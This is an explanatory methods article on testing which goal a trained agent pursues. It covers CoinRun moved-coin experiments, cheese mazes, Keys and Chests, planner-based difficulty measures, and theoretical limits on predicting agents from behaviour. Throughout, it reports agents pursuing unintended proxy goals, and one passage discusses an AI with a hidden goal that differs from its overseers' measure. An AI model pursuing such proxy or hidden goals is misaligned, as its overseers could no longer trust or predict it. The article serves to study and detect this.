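# Holding difficulty, visibility and layout constant when testing what goal an agent pursues

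## What else changes when a test level is edited?

Researchers often test what goal a trained agent pursues by editing its test environment, for example by moving or recolouring the object it learned to collect. If they move the object and the agent still goes to the old place, they infer that its goal was always to reach that place. This inference can be wrong because an edit to one feature usually changes others as well, and the agent may be responding to those.

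The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each time step the program, called the agent, receives an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and picks an action. Sometimes the environment also returns a number, called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. In most recent work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The designers choose the reward but don't write a goal into the network, so "goal" is shorthand for whatever the resulting behaviour appears to aim at.

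Much of the evidence comes from one video game, CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a test of how well agents cope with unfamiliar surroundings. A character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. Only the coin earns a reward. The game ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

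A level is one instance of such an environment, with its walls, objects and starting position. CoinRun's levels are made by a procedural level generator, a program that assembles levels from random choices. It turns a number called a seed into a level, and the same seed always yields the same level. The generator first draws a difficulty setting from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. About four billion seeds are available, so researchers can easily test an agent on levels it has never seen. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, later included a revised CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games.

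### Goals that coincide in training

The standard generator puts the coin at the right-hand end of every level, so "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" describe a successful agent equally well. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) formalise this in *CoinRun*. Let R be a reward of 1 for first touching the coin, and R′ a reward of 1 for first reaching the right-hand end. On the training levels R = R′, so a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

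Bad policies also collect equally little reward under both goals. If the designers had rewarded reaching the right-hand end instead of the coin, the learning algorithm would have received the same rewards and, with the same random choices, produced the same network. Someone watching the agent on training levels can't tell the goals apart either, because the agent would run to the right under either one. Even a hundred thousand levels with different platforms, monsters and backgrounds would not help if the coin were always at the right-hand end.

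The inductive bias of the network and the training method, meaning their tendency to arrive at some solutions more readily than others, determines which solution the agent learns. Running right is easy to learn. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy on the Procgen version with its observations masked out, it still averaged about 5 points out of a possible 10.

### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random accessible spot. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. In such tests, moving the coin is called an edit, a deliberate change to a level made to see how behaviour changes. The coin's position is the goal-relevant feature, the property that a candidate goal refers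 to.

Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned a proxy goal, an unintended goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended one during training. They called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. The edit could reveal this because it produced levels where an agent pursuing the proxy can score badly on the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these distinguishing levels.

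One edit rarely distinguishes between all the goals an agent might be pursuing. The coin in training stood next to a wall, so an agent that ran past a moved coin might have been heading for the wall or moving right. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached that wall, it went through and kept going, which favours "move right" over "move to the wall".

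They also found that agents missed moved coins far less often when 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the basic result with a different learning algorithm. They also found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. So an agent of the same design can learn to find and reach moved coins. It is harder to say whether the original agent already had this skill and lacked only the goal, since varying the coin's position during training may teach both.

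These agents are tiny by current standards (each of Langosco and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on one graphics processor), and they are no longer useful evidence of what AI can do. They matter because they started a method in which researchers take two goals that coincide in training, edit a level so that the goals diverge, and see which one the agent pursues.

### When the agent simply cannot cope

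Low scores on edited levels can also come from a capability failure, in which the agent fails because it cannot see, plan or move well enough in the new situation. In slides for a talk on their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a CoinRun agent whose observations they corrupted by changing the contrast of the image. Such a change can leave every platform, monster and coin in place, but the image no longer looks like those the network was trained on, and the agent's skills do not carry over. Its failure is not evidence about its goal, because an agent in that state would do badly at any goal.

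Capability failures also occur on unedited levels. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) examined an agent that failed about 1 in 200 ordinary CoinRun levels, often because it had no memory.

The *coinrun videos* show an agent that was trained with the coin always at the end of the level and then tested with the coin moved. It dodges monsters and obstacles all the way to the end, where it runs out of time and earns nothing. This is good evidence that it can still play. But Langosco and colleagues counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and they counted these failures on levels like those in training, with the coin typically at the end. They counted goal misgeneralization, where the agent missed the coin and reached the end, on levels with moved coins. Neither count measures how hard the moved coins were to reach for an agent that was trying to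 reach them.

### What moves along with the coin

Moving the coin in a test level may change much more for the agent than the coin's position. The distance to the coin and the hazards on the way may differ. The coin may be on screen at different moments and against a different background. It may or may not lie on the route the agent learned in training. These side effects are changes in difficulty, visibility and layout.

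Difficulty is how hard a level is for an agent trying to reach a given target, measured without using the tested agent's behaviour. If experimenters call a level hard because the agent missed the coin there, using that difficulty to explain the miss would be circular. Because difficulty depends on the target, every moved-coin level has at least two difficulties, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. Moving the coin changes the first but barely affects the second.

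The simplest change is distance. According to Cobbe and colleagues, an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to reach a coin at the end, depending on the level. A coin in the middle is usually closer and has fewer obstacles in front of it, so in this respect the edit tends to make the coin easier to reach.

Other changes have the opposite effect. Shah and colleagues chose a horizontal position for the coin and then dropped it until it landed on something solid, so a nominally sideways move can also raise it onto a platform or crate. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that a sizable share of the moved coins in their data were on ledges, where the agent has to judge whether to jump and how far.

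Monsters also make an agent's goal harder to identify. Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which the standard agent hangs back on the left, away from a coin with monsters nearby, while an agent they trained to seek coins jumps straight to it. They think the standard agent is looking for a way around the monsters and on to the right. That may well be so, but a coin-seeking agent with poor timing might hang back in the same spot, and behaviour on that one level isn't enough to rule this out.

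Experimenters also can't infer a level's difficulty from the generator's settings. Cobbe and colleagues point out that Procgen's "easy" and "hard" modes describe the whole distribution of levels, and that individual levels within each mode vary widely. They believe that more than 99% of levels are solvable, though this isn't strictly guaranteed. That estimate applies to levels as generated, so experimenters who move an object by hand need to check that the agent can still reach it.

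Visibility is whether the object can be detected in the agent's input. In the original CoinRun, that input is a 64 by 64 pixel image centred on the character. In training, the coin comes into view as the character nears the end of the level. A coin in the middle comes into view earlier and can drop out of view again once the character has run past.

Whether the coin stays in view matters a great deal for an agent without memory. The networks that Langosco and colleagues trained had no recurrent part and received one frame at a time, so each action depended only on the current image. Suppose such an agent pursued coins, but a monster forced it to jump over one and the coin then slid off the edge of the picture. Its input would contain no sign of the coin, so it would run on to the end, exactly as an agent that does not pursue coins would. This objection does not apply to every case. Armstrong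 and colleagues show a standard agent jumping endlessly at the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it, while their coin-seeking agent, in the same situation, goes back and collects it.

An object can be on screen and still be hard to notice. Trinh and colleagues note that the coin fills very few pixels compared with elements such as the background pattern, the ground and the monsters. They suggest this is one reason an anomaly detector working on raw images did little to flag misplaced coins. Changing an object's appearance affects visibility more directly, as when Langosco and colleagues replaced a yellow line with a yellow gem and a red line in one of their mazes.

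Visibility is a property of the input and is separate from how the network processes that input. Trinh and colleagues demonstrate the difference with two helper policies trained on the moved-coin levels. At every step, each helper decided whether the original agent should act or hand over to an expert.

- The helper that received the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The coin was therefore detectable in the pixels.
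- The helper that received only the original agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It appeared to go by ledges.

Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. One could call that blindness, and so a capability failure, but Langosco and colleagues count it as goal misgeneralization when an agent does not recognise the coin in a new place and competently goes elsewhere. The dispute is partly about words, and defining visibility by the agent's input does not settle it, but it gives experimenters something they can measure.

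Layout is the arrangement of walls, routes and starting position. Moving the coin doesn't change the walls or the starting position, but it does change where the coin is relative to the routes and, most importantly, whether the old route passes it.

An agent that follows its old route will often run into the coin even after the coin has been moved. Armstrong and colleagues tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude baseline that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. Most of the trained agent's apparent success therefore requires no interest in coins. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the remaining 3.63 percentage points come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, which would also reflect capability rather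 than an interest in coins. Shah and colleagues reached a similar result by making the coin invisible. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward as when the coin was visible.

In practice, the three kinds of side effect are linked. The original CoinRun painted the character's velocity into a corner of the image, and the Procgen version dropped this. Cobbe and colleagues say that the omission alone makes the game significantly harder, so changing what the agent can see changed the difficulty without moving any platforms. Placing the coin on a ledge can change all three at once, since reaching it may require a harder jump, and the coin may appear against a different background and lie above the usual route.

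These changes can make an agent that seeks coins look like one that only runs right, or the reverse. If the coin is on a high ledge, a coin-seeking agent that jumps badly will end up at the right-hand wall, just like an agent that only runs right. If the coin is on the floor in the middle of the usual route, both agents will collect it.

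## When does a change in behaviour count as evidence about the goal?

How often an agent reaches an object on a test level depends on the goal-relevant feature, the difficulty, the visibility and the layout. Call these G, D, V and L, and let B be the share of runs in which the agent reaches the object. Then

B = f(G, D, V, L),

where the function f stands for the trained agent. Training is over, so f stays the same throughout the test and an edit changes only the inputs. Experimenters want to know how f responds to G, because in a test of behaviour that response is the only trace the goal leaves.

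Suppose an edit moves a coin from the end of a level onto a ledge in the middle, so that all four inputs take new values, G′, D′, V′ and L′. Comparing the agent's scores on the two levels gives the total effect of the edit:

f(G′, D′, V′, L′) − f(G, D, V, L).

The effect that bears on the goal is the one with the other three inputs held fixed:

f(G′, D, V, L) − f(G, D, V, L).

The total effect of moving the coin can differ greatly from the effect of its position alone. In an invented example, the agent reaches the coin in 90% of runs when it lies at the end and in 50% when it lies on the ledge, a total effect of 40 percentage points. The experimenters then put the coin on an equally awkward ledge at the end, and the agent reaches it in 55% of runs. With difficulty held constant, only 5 of the 40 points can be attributed to the coin's position.

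That comparison held difficulty fixed at its new value instead of its old one, which is legitimate, but the choice can affect the result. If the ledge is too high for any agent to reach, the score is zero wherever the coin lies, so we can't infer the agent's goal from it. A total effect near zero can also be misleading, because two effects may cancel. For example, moving a coin closer to the start may make it easier to reach but also take it away from the place the agent is heading for.

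Philosophers of science call an edit like this a fat-handed intervention. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, define it as an intervention that influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths, citing Scheines's *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies* (2005). Experimenters who make such an edit can't tell which of their changes made the agent behave differently, even though they have full control over the level. This makes fat-handed edits an awkward case for the warning that opens Scheines's paper, that correlation does not prove causation and only experiments can establish it.

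### One edit and four explanations

Suppose an agent learned to reach a yellow gem that always lay at the end of a corridor during training. The experimenters then move the gem into a side room and paint it red. The agent walks past the room to the end of the corridor. At least four explanations fit this behaviour, and distinguishing them requires testing the agent on more levels.

| Account | Why the agent passes the gem | What else the account predicts | Control that separates it |
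|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent seeks the end of the corridor, or yellow things, and has no interest in gems as such. | It passes the gem even when the gem is easy to reach and plainly visible. | Change the gem's place or colour while keeping difficulty, visibility and layout equal. |
| Difficulty | The agent seeks the gem but can't manage the way into the room. | It also fails when the same obstacle blocks the way to the end of the corridor. | Put the obstacle in the corridor, then clear it from the entrance to the room. |
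| Visibility | The agent seeks the gem, but the gem is off screen or blends into the background. | It collects the gem more often as the gem becomes easier to see. | Keep the gem in the room and give it the contrast and the place on screen that it had in training. |
| Layout | The agent repeats a learned series of turns, and the gem no longer lies on that route. | It goes astray when the usual corridor is closed, even if an equally easy way to the end is open. | Close the corridor and open a detour of the same length. |

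Several accounts can be true at once. An agent may care little about gems and also be bad at entering side rooms.

The first row is also consistent with two goals, because the edit changed place and colour together. Four levels can separate them: a yellow gem at the end of the corridor, a yellow gem in the room, a red gem at the end and a red gem in the room. An agent that seeks the end of the corridor will collect either gem there and neither in the room. An agent that seeks yellow things will go after the yellow gem in both places, and one that seeks gems will go after all four.

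Recolouring a gem is usually easier to interpret than moving it, provided that the new colour is as visible as the old one. A recoloured gem is still the same distance away and behind the same walls, so only its visibility needs checking. Moving the gem can also change its distance and the walls in the way, and either could explain a change in behaviour.

### Fixing the controls before the run

The number of steps an agent walks and the time it spends looking at an object both depend partly on its goal. This is a problem if experimenters use them to control for difficulty and visibility, which they might do because both are easy to record. An agent that wants a gem walks to it, and if the screen is centred on the character, walking towards the gem also keeps it in view.

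In an invented example, an agent is tested in two levels that differ only in the colour of a gem. In both levels the gem is equally visible and lies 10 steps from the start, while the end of the corridor is 30 steps from the start. The agent takes the yellow gem in 80 of 100 runs and the red gem in 30 of 100, and in every other run it walks to the end of the corridor. Because difficulty, visibility and layout are equal, this difference of 50 percentage points is good evidence that the agent's goal involves colour.

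A cautious analyst might adjust for steps walked by comparing only runs of the same length. The agent took the gem in every 10-step run and in no 30-step run, whatever the gem's colour, so the effect of colour disappears within each group. This happens because holding run length fixed also fixes whether the agent took the gem, which is what the experiment was meant to measure.

Discarding runs can do similar harm. If monsters guard the coin, an agent that goes for the coin dies more often than one that runs straight on. Researchers who drop every run in which the character died, assuming that those runs hold no evidence about preferences, remove many of the attempts to get the coin and make the agent look indifferent to it.

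Difficulty and visibility should be measured only with quantities that are fixed before the agent moves, such as the length of the shortest path to the object, the obstacles along that path, and the contrast between the object and its background in the starting image. Anyone with the level's map can compute these without running the agent.

### Conditions for goal misgeneralization

A controlled edit can show that an agent does not respond to the coin. Calling the result goal misgeneralization takes more. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues set three conditions for the test setting:

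1. The agent has the capabilities that the intended goal requires there.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Behaviour is consistent with a goal if the agent performs the corresponding task well without further training. Capability is a looser notion, requiring only that a little extra training would make the agent good at the task quickly compared with training a new agent from scratch. Shah and colleagues call this definition provisional.

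They added the first condition. Langosco and colleagues required only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. Without the first condition, an agent might count as having the wrong goal if its goal is the coin but it can't jump high enough to get it and then runs competently to the wall. But the condition applies to a test setting as a whole. An agent may be able to collect most moved coins but not those on high ledges, so individual levels still need controls even when the agent meets the condition.

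The third condition is too easy to meet if any goal counts. For example, an agent stuck in a corner perfectly achieves the goal of staying in the corner. Shah and colleagues therefore looked for cases in which the agent scores close to the best possible on some nontrivial task.

One of their examples shows a capability failure and a candidate goal failure in the same agent. The agent learned to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, alongside a bot that visited them correctly. When the experimenters flipped the agent's image upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and repeatedly incurred penalties. The agent could observe these penalties, so it had the information it needed to notice that something was wrong.

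Following the wrong bot is clearly competent behaviour and meets the second and third conditions, but whether it meets the first is less certain. When the bot is misleading, an agent whose goal is to visit the spheres in the correct order has to stop following the bot and find the order by exploring. Shah and colleagues list moving through the environment and imitating another agent among the agent's capabilities, but not exploring to find an unknown order. Swapping the bot may have made the intended task harder as well as separating it from imitation, which would make this edit fat-handed too.

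### Distinguishing levels and two checks

Experimenters can use the conditions to decide what to conclude from a test, but they also need to know which levels can serve as tests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, gives a definition that uses two reward functions, R for the intended goal and R̃ for the proxy goal. Let V^R(π; θ) be the expected return of a policy π on level θ under R, where the return is the sum of rewards with later rewards counting for less.

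A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ).

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. This shortfall is the policy's regret. With C = 0, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing.

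The definition counts a level as distinguishing if even one policy does as well as possible on the proxy goal but badly on the intended goal. In one of the environments, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze of 13 by 13 squares. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner during training, so the proxy goal is to reach that corner. Suppose a test level has reachable cheese somewhere else, but walls seal off the corner. No policy can achieve the proxy goal there, so all policies are equally good at it, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing. Yet an experimenter would learn little from watching a corner-seeking mouse in it, because the mouse can't reach the corner and might wander into the cheese by accident.

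The definition also doesn't require anything else to stay the same, so a distinguishing level can be far harder than any level in training. A low score on distinguishing levels could therefore reflect either the agent's goal or the difficulty, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran two checks on their agents.

The first check was the agents' return on 256 non-distinguishing levels. If an agent did badly there too, its problem would be general incompetence. The second was the agents' proxy return on 256 distinguishing levels, calculated with a reward function never used in training. In the corner maze, agents got 1 point the first time they reached the corner. In a second maze, the cheese was usually on a dish in training and away from it in the test, so agents got 1 point for reaching the dish.

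In both mazes, every training method produced agents that scored well on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels, the proxy return mirrored the true return, which suggests that agents that missed the cheese could still reach the corner or the dish. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, agents in the corner maze misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

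These checks rule out the simplest capability failure, in which the agent can't act competently on unfamiliar levels. They're stronger in the dish maze than in the corner maze. A mouse that nearly always found its cheese in the top-left corner has had a lot of practice going up and left, but little making long journeys down and right. It could want the cheese, be poor at reaching the bottom-right of a maze, and still pass the first check. If it tended to drift to the corner when it failed, it would also earn a high proxy return. In the dish maze, the cheese and dish were usually together in training, but at a random place in each level. A mouse that can reach the dish anywhere has therefore shown most of the skill it needs to reach the cheese anywhere.

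In the dish maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish six times in the input and the cheese once, to encourage agents to learn about the dish. The result clearly shows an agent pursuing the dish, but it is weak evidence of which object an agent would favour if both were equally prominent.

### Why Keys and Chests resists the checks

The third environment, Keys and Chests, is harder to interpret. The mouse earns 1 point for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key is nearly always sensible. Test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that has learned to value keys for their own sake will waste time collecting more than it can use.

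An agent whose only goal is to open chests also needs keys. Sometimes it should make a short detour for a second key before opening the first chest, if the time saved on the second chest outweighs the delay to the first. The intended goal and the proxy therefore lead to similar actions much of the time, and they differ mainly in how long a detour they justify for a key. To find the best return on a level, the experimenters' program compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

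This also leaves no obvious proxy reward to score the agents by, because any ratio of points for keys to points for chests would be arbitrary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. Since a test level has only 3 chests, carrying more than 3 keys suggests that the agent overvalues keys.

Picking up keys only suggests that the agent is pursuing them, because an agent with no special interest in keys will also pick them up if they lie on the shortest path between the chests. This is more likely with 10 keys in the maze than with the 3 used in training. The first check has an exception here too. Agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did not score well on unseen levels with few keys and many chests.

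Shah and colleagues faced a similar problem with an agent that collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Shields, like keys, are useful for something else. But a shield has no use once the monsters are gone, and the agent can see when none are left. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone in 200-step episodes. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. It still collected some apples, and Shah and colleagues place its goal partway between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. A test that allows only two answers, intended goal or proxy, would misdescribe such an agent.

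### Is distance part of the goal?

Keys and Chests also raises an objection to the whole scheme. The agent has to weigh the length of a detour against the value of a key, so it must consider distance to pursue its goal. If distance is part of the goal, "goal" and "difficulty" are not separate inputs, and it makes no sense to hold one fixed while changing the other.

The way reinforcement learning discounts rewards partly supports the objection. In the cheese mazes, the best possible return on a level is γ^(d−1), where d is the number of steps to the cheese and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used γ = 0.999, so cheese 10 steps away is worth 0.991 and cheese 100 steps away is worth 0.906. Moving the cheese farther away makes the level harder and also lowers what the cheese is worth under the intended goal.

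Such a small discount can still change an agent's choice. Suppose a red gem is worth 1 to an agent and a yellow gem 0.95. With the same discount factor, the agent prefers the red gem unless it is more than 51 steps farther away than the yellow one. Neither its goal nor its ability to reach the gems changes with the distance. An experimenter who moved the red gem 60 steps back and saw the agent turn to the yellow one might wrongly conclude that it seeks yellow things. Danger has the same effect. If the agent dies in half of its attempts at a jump, the gem behind the jump is worth half as much to it.

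But the objection applies only when the agent values more than one thing. An agent that values only the coin gains nothing by reaching the wall at the end of the level. A discounted reward is still worth more than zero, so distance alone gives the agent no reason to pass up a reachable coin and run to the wall. If it does so, its goal is something other than the coin alone.

Equal distance and equal danger still make a fair comparison for agents with mixed goals. They reduce the value of both objects by the same factor, so the agent's choice shows which one it values more. Experimenters can measure how much more by varying the distance in steps. Which features to hold fixed depends on the candidate goals. Distance should be held fixed when the candidates are "seek red gems" and "seek yellow gems", but not when they are "seek red gems" and "seek the nearest gem", because distance is then part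 of a candidate goal.

For the second pair, no edit can change which gem is nearest without changing some distance. Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss a similar case in biology. The leaves of a Mimosa fold when someone touches the plant, and the folding consists of changes in some of its cells. Nobody can intervene on the folding without also changing those cells, so every intervention on it is fat-handed. *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) uses the same idea and points out that the experiments that reveal causes look much like those that reveal what a thing is made of. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that if researchers keep looking for a surgical intervention, which changes only one of two things, and never find it, they have some reason to think that the two are not separate. Experimenters who can't separate a feature from distance on any level they build should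 likewise ask whether distance is part of what they mean by that feature.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Even a perfectly controlled edit tests only one change, and researchers usually want to know what the agent will do after changes they haven't tried. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on such predictions. They assume that the agent always picks the action it expects to be best according to its own model of the world, and that this model is correct about the effects of every action in the training environment. They then ask whether an observer who sees how the agent behaves in that environment, and how well it does, can rule out any action in a changed one.

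A change in behaviour is often not evidence about the goal, as a medical example shows. An AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and a patient's outcome depends partly on blood pressure, which has two possible values. In training, 40% of patients have the first value. All of these patients do well under treatment 1, and half do well under treatment 0. A new drug then sets everyone's blood pressure to the first value.

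For the other 60% of patients, nobody has seen what happens at that blood pressure. The AI's model may predict that treatment 1 would fail for all of them and treatment 0 would succeed. Treatment 1 would then succeed in 40% of all patients and treatment 0 in 80%, a disadvantage of 0.4 for treatment 1. If the model predicts the reverse, treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.8. Both models are consistent with everything the observer saw in training, so the observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose.

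Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out that an agent will take some action after a change that fixes a variable at a known value. The condition is easier to meet if that value was common in training. An agent is easier to predict if its model is also correct in several altered environments, because each environment excludes some of the models the agent might have. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any action.

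Edited levels are still useful despite these results. Experimenters don't have to predict what an agent will do on a level they run, and the theorem about several environments is a reason to run many different edits. But the results do limit what can be inferred from those runs, since an agent that ignores a moved coin on a hundred controlled levels may still behave differently on a level that changes a variable none of the hundred changed. The theorems also describe ideal agents with accurate models. Small game-playing networks aren't ideal and aren't known to have such models, so their behaviour may be even harder to predict.

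The theorems also assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, which is what experimenters who move the coin are trying to find out. Bellot and colleagues discuss hidden goals using an example in which the medical AI maximises its own notion of health, which differs from the outcome that doctors record. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, they can't infer anything about the AI's choices in the new environment. If the AI's notion agrees with the doctors' in at least 90% of the cases that doctors record as healthy, the observer can infer that the gap for treatment 1 is no lower than −0.64. That bound is −0.4 when the observer knows the goal and −1 when they know nothing about it.

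## How can path length and planners measure a level's difficulty?

Experimenters can measure much of a level's difficulty with a planner, a search algorithm that solves the level using full knowledge of its map and rules. The simplest measure it provides is each target's optimal path length d, the fewest steps from the start to that target.

### Finding the shortest path

A planner treats the level as a graph. In a maze, each open square is a node, and an edge joins two squares if the agent can step from one to the other. In a game like CoinRun, a node must also record the character's speed and the positions of the monsters, since these affect which moves are safe.

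Breadth-first search labels the starting square 0, its open neighbours 1, their unlabelled open neighbours 2, and so on. The target's label is d. If the search runs out of squares before it reaches the target, no path exists and d is infinite.

A* search finds the same d but usually examines fewer squares. For each square, it adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining, then continues from the square with the lowest total. In a grid without diagonal moves, the estimate can be the Manhattan distance, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between the square and the target. Walls can make the real path longer than this but never shorter, so the estimate is never too high and A* always finds a shortest path.

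The Floyd–Warshall algorithm finds the distances between all pairs of squares. It starts with a table that holds 0 for each square and itself, 1 for neighbouring squares and infinity for all other pairs. Then it takes each square k in turn and checks whether going through k shortens the path between any squares i and j:

d(i, j) ← min(d(i, j), d(i, k) + d(k, j)).

This takes more computation than one breadth-first search, but it is worthwhile when a level has many targets. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses it for all three of its mazes.

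The planner has to account for the level's rules as well as its walls. In the dish maze, touching the dish ends the episode, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat the dish as an obstacle when it lies apart from the cheese. Moving the dish can therefore lengthen or block the path to the cheese, even if the cheese doesn't move.

### From path length to regret

In the cheese mazes, the best achievable return is γ^(d−1), where d is the length of the optimal path. Discounting multiplies the reward of 1 by γ for each earlier step, so an agent that arrives on step n earns γ^(n−1), and it can arrive no sooner than step d. If the target is unreachable, d is infinite and the best return is 0.

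The regret of the agent's policy π is its shortfall from this best return:

G^R(π; θ) = max V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. With γ = 0.999, a mouse that takes 50 steps to reach cheese 10 steps away earns 0.952 instead of 0.991, so its regret is 0.039. A mouse that never gets there has a regret of 0.991.

Regret accounts for how much return a level offers, but it also depends on what the agent did. It is a score for the agent, so it can't measure the level's difficulty.

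Experimenters without a planner sometimes estimate the best return from the agent's own record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that select high-regret levels for further practice. One version took the best return to be the highest the agent had achieved on that level. If the agent has never reached the cheese on a level, both this estimate and the estimated regret are 0, even if the cheese is easy to reach. In Keys and Chests, agents rarely scored well by luck on levels with few chests. The most flexible of these methods did worse there than ordinary training when it relied on the agent's record, but it did well when a planner supplied the true best return.

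### Small errors over longer paths

An agent may miss distant targets more often than near ones even though its goal is the same. Suppose it has a 3% chance at each step of making a mistake from which it never recovers. Its chance of reaching a target d steps away is 0.97^d, which is 88.5% at 4 steps and 69.4% at 12. An experimenter who moved a coin from 4 steps away to 12 would see the success rate fall by 19 percentage points and might conclude that the agent cared about the coin's old position. But the agent would also succeed 69.4% of the time if the coin stayed in its old position and the agent started 12 steps from it.

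How much distance affects difficulty depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose the same agent can undo a wrong step by taking one step back, and the experimenters stop each run after 1.5 times the optimal path length. The agent now reaches a target 4 steps away 98.8% of the time and a target 12 steps away 99.8% of the time, because the longer run leaves time to undo three mistakes and the shorter run only one. Experimenters who use path length to match levels therefore also need to match the hazards along the path and the spare time.

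### Equal distance, unequal difficulty

Some routes are also harder to find than others of the same length. In an open grid, 924 shortest paths, each 12 steps long, lead to a target 6 rows and 6 columns away. In a maze without loops, only one path leads to a target 12 steps away, and any wrong turn leads away from it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how such differences affect GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and chose one move at a time. Its instructions were to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible.

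The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide. Wall density took six values from 0, a fully open grid, to 1, a maze without loops. Arghal and colleagues generated 10 grids for each of the 30 combinations and ran the model 10 times on each grid, stopping any run that reached 1.5 times the optimal path length. They used A* to find the optimal moves and measured the model's accuracy as the share of its moves that were optimal.

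| Grid width | Accuracy | Wall density | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1.0 | 66.6% |

The accuracies for each width are averaged over all densities, and those for each density over all widths. These averages don't hold distance constant, and larger grids allow longer paths. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with distance up to 20 steps. But when Arghal and colleagues controlled for the other factors, accuracy fell most consistently with grid size and wall density, and distance had a significant effect only in the larger grids.

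The model's instructions were the same on every grid, yet a third of its moves were suboptimal in the densest mazes and none were in open grids. Part of this gap arises because a lapse of attention, treated as a random move, lowers accuracy more in a maze. A random move is right about half the time in an open grid, where two of the four moves usually lead towards the target, but only a quarter of the time in a maze without loops.

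These percentages describe a small model run at low reasoning effort, because at higher settings it failed to finish its reasoning on large, dense grids. Stronger models would probably need harder grids to show the same pattern. Even so, experimenters who match only path length may compare a target in the open with one in a maze, and mistake the difference in difficulty for a preference. They should also match grid size and wall density. Rotating or mirroring a level preserves all three, so it is a convenient way to build controls.

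Another simple measure is the ratio of the shortest path to the straight-line distance, which shows how much the walls lengthen the agent's route. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot navigation contest whose organisers required a ratio of at least 1.05 to rule out easy episodes.

### When the order of targets matters

When a task has several targets in a fixed order, a planner only needs to find the shortest route through them in that order. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) does this with A* for 180 tasks in the video game Minecraft. If the order is free, the planner also has to compare orders, as in *Multi-goal Audio-visual Navigation using Sound Direction Map* (2023), where the reference is the shortest path that reaches all the goals.

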